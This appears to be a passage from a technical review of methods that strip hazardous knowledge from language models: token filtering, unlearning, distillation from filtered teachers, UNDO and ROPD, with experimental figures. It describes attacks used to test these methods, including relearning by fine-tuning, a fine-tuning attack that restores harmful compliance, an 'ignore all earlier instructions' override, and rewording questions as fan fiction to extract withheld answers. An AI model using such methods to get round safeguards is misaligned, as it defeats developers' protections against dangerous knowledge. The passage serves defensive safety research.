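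A developer who filters out a hazardous subject creates this kind of gap, because the student's training text no longer resembles the questions the developer will test it on. The reassuring average may therefore not apply. The gap was also wide in the GPQA experiments in *Data Laundering*, where students trained on medical or reading questions and then took a test of graduate-level science.

### Filtering single tokens from text

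The best evidence on skipping flagged positions comes from pretraining without a teacher. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on text with medical content filtered out. They compared deleting whole documents with two token-level edits, loss masking and removal (here, replacing the tokens with a placeholder).

They express the effect as a compute slowdown. With token removal, their largest model did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute, a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. With document filtering, the slowdown was only about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

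The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their scores on other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably fall, though token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology. When both methods suppressed medical knowledge equally, filtering tokens preserved more knowledge of biology than filtering documents, because a document filter also discards the harmless sentences around a medical phrase.

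Relearning tests showed clearer differences between the token-level edits. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. They did the same with a model that had learned medicine and then undergone RMU, an unlearning method that redirects hidden states. The largest models needed the following amounts of medical text.

| Method | Medical text needed, relative to RMU |
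|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Loss masking | 3 |
| Token removal | 13 |

Token removal therefore offered about four times as much resistance as loss masking. A model that reads medical words without having to predict them probably still learns something useful about them. These figures show which method leaves less medical knowledge in the model, but without a perfectly filtered oracle, they can't show how much remains.

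The models could also still recognize medical text after removal. A linear probe on the filtered models distinguished medical tokens from others almost as well as one on the unfiltered model, especially at larger sizes. But the filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. This is close to what a developer would want for a hazardous subject, since the student can recognize and refuse it without knowing much about it. Erasing a subject label from hidden states has roughly the opposite effect.

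### Mistakes in the flags

Filtering was sensitive to errors in the classifier. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens. When they randomly flipped some of its decisions, even a small increase in errors made filtering substantially less effective, though further increases had progressively smaller effects.

Lowering the threshold for flagging text compensated for a weak classifier, though performance fell somewhat on all subjects. A lower threshold flags more harmless text, but it also catches more medical text, and larger models can relearn much of the harmless material from what remains. Aggressive filtering is therefore more attractive to developers with plenty of text and computing power.

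The developer may not need to label every token by hand. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents still learned to flag individual tokens, and filtering with them worked only slightly less well. This would help when experts can identify suspect passages on a hazardous subject but don't have time to mark each word.

### What carries over to soft labels

A developer can apply both token-level edits in distillation, and the relearning results favor the placeholder over skipping the loss alone. A low threshold should also help, because it skips more positions where the teacher could reveal the subject.

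The size of the benefit may not carry over to logit distillation, where a classifier error exposes the student to more information. If the classifier misses a medical position in ordinary pretraining, the model is trained on one medical word. In logit distillation, the same error can give the student the teacher's probabilities for every plausible word at that position, which the teacher learned from all the medical text in its training data.

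Positions that are correctly left unflagged can also leak, like the sentence about yeast in the baking example. In the bear experiment, the students acquired a clear preference from filtered text, but not when the researchers also masked the names.

Filtering will not necessarily become more effective as students grow. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger unfiltered models learned more from the medical text, while the filtered models had little medical text to learn from. In distillation, a larger student may also learn more from the medical traces in its teacher's soft labels. Measuring which effect is larger would require distilling students of several sizes from an unfiltered teacher on filtered text, with and without masking the medical candidates, and comparing how quickly they relearn medicine.

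## Language-model experiments with an unlearned or substituted teacher

Instead of editing the teacher's signal, a developer can distill from a teacher that lacks the hazardous knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using language models small enough that they could also train an oracle for comparison. They found that even a perfect teacher doesn't protect a student whose starting weights already contain the knowledge.

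### Matching an oracle

The experiments used two harmless stand-ins for harmful capabilities. In the language task, the goal was a model that knew English but not Korean. The informed model had 100 million parameters and trained on two billion tokens, split evenly between English and Korean. The oracle had the same design and trained on one billion tokens of English.

In the arithmetic task, the model should add and subtract but not multiply or divide. The models had 300 million parameters and were trained on equations, short word problems and English text. The oracle was trained on the same kinds of text, but with additional English text replacing the multiplication and division.

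Lee and colleagues then distilled each oracle into two students, one starting from random weights and the other from a copy of the informed model. The distillation text included the withheld subject, so on a Korean sentence, for example, the students learned the predictions of a model that had never been trained on Korean. Both students ended up matching the oracle's outputs almost perfectly.

In the relearning test, the researchers fine-tuned the oracle and both students on the withheld subject for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens for Korean and 2 million for arithmetic. They tried ten learning rates and compared each model's fastest relearning. The student with random starting weights relearned at about the same speed as the oracle. The copy relearned much faster at every learning rate.

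The signal in this experiment met the strictest standard of success because it came from the oracle itself, so the copy's head start must have come from its starting weights. Training on the oracle's outputs taught the copy to stop showing the knowledge but left intact much of what it needed to use that knowledge.

A made-up network with two weights and output $ab$ shows how this can happen. The withheld task requires an output of 2. The informed model has $a=2$ and $b=1$, and suppression lowers $b$ to 0, so its output becomes 0. A fresh model with $a=0.1$ and $b=0$ also outputs 0, so asking the models questions cannot distinguish them. If both are then fine-tuned on the task with the loss $\tfrac12(ab-2)^2$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises $b$ by $0.1\times 2a$. This is 0.4 in the suppressed model and 0.02 in the fresh one, so their outputs become 0.8 and 0.002.

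### Distilling from an unlearned teacher

No developer has an oracle for a real hazard, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with unlearned teachers. They treated the informed models with one of three methods:

- GradDiff, short for gradient difference, raises the model's error on the withheld subject while lowering it on everything else.
- MaxEnt, short for maximum entropy, trains the model to give all tokens equal probability on the withheld subject.
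- RMU redirects the model's hidden states on the withheld subject toward a random vector.

They then distilled each unlearned teacher into a randomly initialized student of the same design, using the informed model's original training data. They call this method Unlearn-and-Distill. The students relearned the withheld subject much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

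Unlearning required labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, and the distillation text needed no labels. Filtering the data would have required a label for every document.

RMU on arithmetic gave the weakest result. The student still relearned more slowly than its teacher, but the improvement was smaller than with the other methods. Lee and colleagues suggest that the teacher's quality was responsible. This table gives the teachers' accuracy, not the students'.

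| Arithmetic teacher | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| After MaxEnt | 80% | 1.3% |
| After RMU | 62% | 6.8% |

The 6.8% probably understates what the RMU teacher could pass on, because a teacher that answers "7 × 8" incorrectly may still assign a higher probability to 56 than to most other numbers.

Students resisted relearning well even though their unlearned teachers' output distributions were easy to recognize as edited and did not closely resemble an oracle's. MaxEnt raised the teacher's average loss on Korean text from 3.47 to 12.38. Guessing uniformly over Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would give a loss of 12.45, so the MaxEnt teacher was close to uniform. GradDiff raised the loss above 30, so its teacher gave the correct Korean tokens almost no probability.

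The withheld subject is easy to recognize in both tasks, by its script in one and by a multiplication or division sign in the other. Hazardous biology is harder to distinguish from permitted text, so an unlearned teacher is more likely to reveal some of it in contexts that seem harmless.

### Can unlearning work without a fresh student?

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives a more hopeful account of unlearning in an existing model. It attributes fast relearning to the disruption that unlearning usually causes to the model's other abilities. In 50 unlearning runs, a fine-tuning attack easily reversed any loss of accuracy on hazardous questions that occurred after this disruption exceeded 0.1%, but it never recovered the accuracy lost before that point.

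This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results on Korean. The MaxEnt setting that Lee and colleagues chose raised the loss on English text by 1.1%, about ten times the 0.1% threshold, and a more careful method might have left less of a head start. But a developer who relies on such a method has to keep the disruption extremely small, and the threshold came from trial and error in one set of experiments. A student that starts from random weights doesn't depend on this precision, because it has no hidden knowledge of its own.

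### Damaging the weights before distillation

Training a student from scratch is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore also tested a cheaper method called UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. The developer first unlearns the subject, then damages a copy of the unlearned model and repairs the copy by distilling from the undamaged one. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

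where $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ are the weights after unlearning and $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new network. The developer chooses $\alpha$, the amount of damage, and $\beta$, the scale of the noise. When $\alpha=0$ the copy is undamaged, and when both are 1 it is a completely fresh student.

For example, with $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give $0.4\times0.5+0.6\times0.1\times0.2=0.212$. Most of the change comes from shrinking the original weight, since the noise adds only 0.012. In the experiments, $\alpha$ also had a much larger effect on relearning than $\beta$.

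Lee and colleagues repaired each copy until it recovered at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the permitted subject, or had gone through the pretraining data once. They measured robustness on a scale from unlearning alone to perfect data filtering:

$$\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{unlearning}}}{P_{\text{filtering}}-P_{\text{unlearning}}}$$

where $P$ is the model's performance after relearning. A score of 0 means that UNDO added no protection, and 1 means that it matched filtering. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the computing cost, and even $\alpha=0.2$ helped noticeably. For arithmetic, there was little benefit until $\alpha$ reached about 0.55.

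At its strongest setting, UNDO matched data filtering with 60–80% of the compute, measured in training steps. A distillation step takes more compute than an ordinary one because the teacher also has to process the text. If the teacher and student are the same size, this adds about a third, which would bring the range to 80–107%. The compute saving is therefore clearer for a developer who was going to distill anyway.

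But that developer usually wants a smaller model, and UNDO as described here produces a student the same size as the teacher. A smaller student would normally start from its own random weights or from a separate pretrained model. If it starts from a pretrained model, the developer would need to check whether that model already has the hazardous knowledge.

Lee and colleagues also compared UNDO with methods designed to make unlearning hard to reverse, including UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own edited logits. Several of these methods appeared to work well before relearning but deteriorated under longer attacks. On the Korean and arithmetic tasks, UNDO best combined retained ability with resistance to relearning.

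### A test on hazardous knowledge

Lee and colleagues also applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a publicly available model with about two billion parameters. They measured hazardous knowledge with the biology and computer security questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice benchmark. They first used MaxEnt or RMU to make the model unlearn the subject, then damaged and repaired the model. They tested the result with relearning attacks that used different datasets, text lengths and learning rates, and reported the most successful attack.

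UNDO slowed relearning in both subjects, regardless of the unlearning method. But the model scored an average of 4.88% lower on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Other methods achieved a similar balance between safety and general ability, so UNDO's clear advantage on the smaller tasks did not carry over.

The researchers probably used too little data for the repair. They distilled Gemma-2-2B on 300 million tokens, only 0.015% as many as the two trillion used in its original training. In the smaller experiments, a model with $\alpha=0.6$ needed about 35% of its pretraining data to recover for language and 20% for arithmetic. The next table gives Gemma's MMLU accuracy after repair at several levels of damage.

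| Damage, $\alpha$ | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers therefore used $\alpha=0.25$ with no noise, which multiplies every weight by 0.75 and leaves the model far from a fresh student. The experiment supports the idea that damaging and repairing a model makes unlearning harder to reverse, but it doesn't show how well Unlearn-and-Distill would remove hazardous biology knowledge from a new student. Lee and colleagues expect AI companies to get better results because they have more computing power and the original training data.

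### Choosing a teacher for each example

Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, switched between two teachers to repair models that an attacker had fine-tuned. The attacker teaches the model a useful skill, such as writing database queries, while also teaching it to comply with harmful requests. The defender wants to keep the skill and restore the refusals.

Their method, Routing-based On-Policy Distillation (ROPD), uses the original model as the safety teacher and the compromised model as the task teacher. The target at position $t$ depends on the source of the example $x$:

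$$q_t=\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{task}}(\cdot\mid x_{<t}) & \text{if } x \text{ is a task example}\\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(\cdot\mid x_{<t}) & \text{if } x \text{ is a harmful request}\end{cases}$$

The student starts as a copy of the compromised model. It learns to match the teacher's probability for each of the teacher's top K tokens, and the total probability of all remaining tokens, which are grouped as one item much like the ghost token described earlier.

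In one test, the attacked version of Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 62.1% of harmful requests. After ROPD, it complied with 2.4%, and its accuracy on database queries rose from 61.1% to 62.6%. ROPD also worked well on Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models, and on summarizing dialogues and writing shell commands.

The repaired Llama model complied much more often when the researchers replaced its usual chat template with a minimal one, accepting 19.7% of requests. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the repair depends on the prompt. However, the original model, which served as the safety teacher, also complied with 18.6% of requests in the minimal format. The repaired model was therefore almost as safe as its teacher in both formats, and much of its remaining weakness came from that teacher.

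A test across prompt formats is more worrying for a developer who uses a switch. After repair with examples in the minimal format, the model still complied with 26.0% to 41.6% of harmful requests in the chat format that the attacker had used, depending on the amount of repair data. Adding more data reduced compliance only slowly. Replacing the target in one kind of context evidently doesn't ensure that the student behaves safely in another.

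The two teachers mostly worked as intended. In a test that used the minimal format throughout, removing the task teacher lowered query accuracy from 60.7% to 56.3% and barely changed compliance with harmful requests, from 20.1% to 23.0%. Using a task teacher that had never seen the harmful examples raised query accuracy to 69.2%, though compliance also rose to 25.3%.

ROPD routes each example using a source label that is always correct. A developer who sanitizes pretraining text would have to rely on a classifier, and these results don't measure what happens when the classifier misses text it should flag. The student also starts as a copy of the compromised model, so it could learn to refuse harmful requests while keeping the knowledge it used to answer them.

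### A teacher that only pretends not to know

The easiest substitute for a filtered teacher is the informed model with an instruction to behave as if it lacked the knowledge. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) used such a teacher to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The teacher was the model with a prompt to answer as if it had never known about the books, and the student was the same model without the prompt. For each question, the student learned to match the teacher's 1,000 highest logits at the first token of the answer.

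The training set contained only 100 questions about Harry Potter and 100 general ones, with no answers. Matching a single token is a reasonable shortcut in this experiment because the first word of a response often determines whether the model answers or refuses. Matching one token would not be enough to teach a new student model ordinary language.

Zhong and colleagues also tried a teacher that they had over-unlearned with gradient ascent. The table compares the resulting students. The Harry Potter and general scores measure how much a model's answers overlap with the correct ones.

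| Teacher | Harry Potter questions | General questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.0 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Prompted model | 4.9 | 78.3 | 61.5 |
| Gradient-ascent model | 19.5 | 42.9 | 54.5 |
| Gradient-ascent model, for Harry Potter questions only | 20.3 | 77.8 | 57.6 |

The teacher unlearned by gradient ascent, with no protection for other knowledge, scored zero on Harry Potter. Its students still kept about half of the original score, and they lost more general ability than the prompted model's student did. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a teacher whose general ability has collapsed is unsuitable for distillation. Averaging the prompted model's logits with those of two unlearned teachers also gave worse results than using the prompted model alone.

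Part of this finding should also apply to fresh students, which can't learn good general predictions from a broken teacher. But the high Harry Potter scores may occur only in students that already know the books. A broken teacher's logits may give such a student too little guidance to replace its existing answers, and a fresh student has none to replace. GradDiff also pushed Lee and colleagues' teacher to an extreme loss on Korean, but the fresh student distilled from that teacher still resisted relearning.

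DUET reduced another model's accuracy on the WMDP questions without lowering its MMLU score. The accuracy of that model, Zephyr-7B, fell from 63.7% to 29.4% for biology and from 43.7% to 26.6% for computer security. These results meet or nearly meet the least demanding standard of success.

The student resisted an override instruction much better than the prompted teacher did. When Zhong and colleagues told the models to ignore all earlier instructions, the prompted teacher's Harry Potter score rose from 4.5 to 37.6, while DUET's score was 7.3. *Visual-Noise Guided In-Context Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar advantage for distillation in models that also process images. But when Zhong and colleagues rewrote the questions as academic research or fan fiction, DUET gave the answer in 35.6% of attempts.

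Zhong and colleagues didn't run a relearning test on DUET. Such a test would be important because *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that fine-tuning on the withheld subject undoes unlearning more severely than fine-tuning on other subjects. The oracle-matching experiment suggests that DUET would do poorly, since its student starts with all the knowledge it is supposed to lose.

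### How much a missed flag reveals

ROPD and DUET both repair existing models, so neither shows what a fresh student would learn from two teachers. We can still estimate how much of the informed teacher's signal would reach it. Suppose the distillation text contains $N$ hazardous positions and the classifier has a recall of $r$, which is the share of those positions that it flags. The number of hazardous positions scored by the informed teacher is

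$$N(1-r)$$

For one million hazardous positions, this gives the following results. The last column assumes the developer stores 256 logits per position, as Google DeepMind did for Gemma 3.

| Recall | Missed positions | Stored logits from the informed teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100,000 | 25.6 million |
| 99% | 10,000 | 2.56 million |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 256,000 |

A recall of 99% still leaves 10,000 positions where the student receives the teacher's unsanitized output on a hazardous subject. In Tang and colleagues' bear experiment, a few hundred texts transferred most of the preference when the student reused them many times. This suggests that a small remainder can matter, but it doesn't show that 10,000 positions would be enough to teach a laboratory procedure, which is much more complex than a preference.

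The arrangement of the missed positions also matters. If the million positions belong to 5,000 passages of 200 tokens each, a classifier that judges whole passages and misses 1% of them leaves 50 complete passages. A classifier that misses 1% of tokens at random leaves the same 10,000 positions, but scattered at about two per passage. When the text describes a procedure, complete passages are probably more dangerous because the student can learn the steps in order. Classifiers tend to miss text with unusual wording, so their mistakes are likely to cluster.

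Lowering the classifier's threshold raises recall but also sends more harmless text to the filtered teacher. Suppose one token in 100,000 is hazardous in a training run of 14 trillion tokens, the length of Gemma 3's. The run then contains 140 million hazardous tokens. If the classifier catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless text, it flags about 1,000 harmless tokens for every hazardous one. The filtered teacher still scores only about 1% of the text, so the developer can probably tolerate many false alarms. However, the classifier misses 1.4 million hazardous tokens, which go to the informed teacher.

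These figures also leave out harmless contexts in which the informed teacher reveals the secret, such as the sentence about yeast. If this happened at only one harmless position in ten million, a run of 14 trillion tokens would contain 1.4 million such positions even with perfect recall, as many as the missed flags.

### The student can learn the switch

To imitate both teachers well, a student has to learn roughly where the boundary between flagged and unflagged contexts is.

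In the kite festival example, the filtered teacher gives Quellmoor a probability of 0.01 and the informed teacher gives it 0.80. Suppose 100 phrasings of the question are equally common in the text and the classifier misses one of them. If the student can't distinguish the phrasings, the forward KL is lowest when it gives the average of the targets:

$$0.99\times0.01+0.01\times0.80=0.0179$$

The leak makes Quellmoor more likely, but the town is still a very unlikely answer. If the student can recognize the missed phrasing, it can match both teachers exactly, giving Quellmoor 0.80 for that phrasing and 0.01 for the rest. An ordinary question test would probably miss the leak, even though anyone who happened to use that phrasing would get the answer.

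A more capable student should be better at making such distinctions, so it might look as safe as a smaller student on average while keeping more of the secret behind the switch. Fine-tuning could then make it give the same answer to the other 99 phrasings faster than it could teach it an unknown fact, and a relearning test would detect the difference.

This is a prediction from the loss function, and real students may blur the boundary or fail to learn rare phrasings. Lee and colleagues' language task would be a convenient test. A researcher could distill one fresh student entirely from an unlearned teacher and another from two teachers, with a known share of Korean text left unflagged, then compare how quickly both relearn Korean.

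### Using one filtered teacher throughout

If the developer uses one filtered teacher for the whole run, missed flags and harmless contexts cannot expose the informed teacher's knowledge. Any leak must come from knowledge remaining in the filtered teacher.

The developer may still need a classifier to filter the teacher's training data, and it may miss the same 1% of hazardous text. These mistakes reveal less than they would with a switch, because the filtered teacher trains on 10,000 hazardous tokens instead of a million and its predictions reflect only what it could learn from those. With a switch, a teacher that learned from the full million supplies the predictions at the 10,000 missed positions.

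An unlearned teacher takes less compute to produce than one trained without the hazardous text, but it may suppress hazardous knowledge only in contexts it detects as hazardous. If a model treated with RMU, for instance, fails to detect that a context is hazardous, its predictions there may be almost the same as before unlearning. Lee and colleagues' results show that such leaks can be small when the withheld subject is easy to recognize. For a subject that overlaps heavily with permitted knowledge, a teacher trained without the hazardous text seems safer.

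The main disadvantage of using one filtered teacher is that the student inherits all its weaknesses. On addition and subtraction, which the student was supposed to learn, MaxEnt lowered the score of Lee and colleagues' teacher from 87.5% to 80%, and RMU lowered it to 62%. On the language task, MaxEnt raised the loss on English text by only about 1.1%. If a switch had used that teacher for 1% of the English text, the average loss would have risen by about 0.011%.

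Switching helps less if the filtered teacher is weak mainly in subjects close to the hazard. The classifier would send much of that text to the filtered teacher anyway, so the student would lose similar abilities under both arrangements. Switching helps most when unlearning has damaged abilities unrelated to the hazard, and a better unlearning method might avoid that damage.

A compromise is to use the filtered teacher for a much broader subject than the hazard, such as all of biology and chemistry, and the informed teacher for subjects such as law or programming. A classifier can recognize biology more reliably than its few dangerous parts, and the informed teacher is less likely to reveal a laboratory procedure in a text about contract law. This wouldn't stop a general trait from passing to the student, because such a trait can affect the teacher's predictions on any subject.

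The choice also depends on compute. Training a filtered teacher from scratch requires a second large pretraining run, while Lee and colleagues' MaxEnt unlearning took at most 100 steps on the language task. But a developer who distills several students from the same filtered teacher only has to train it once.
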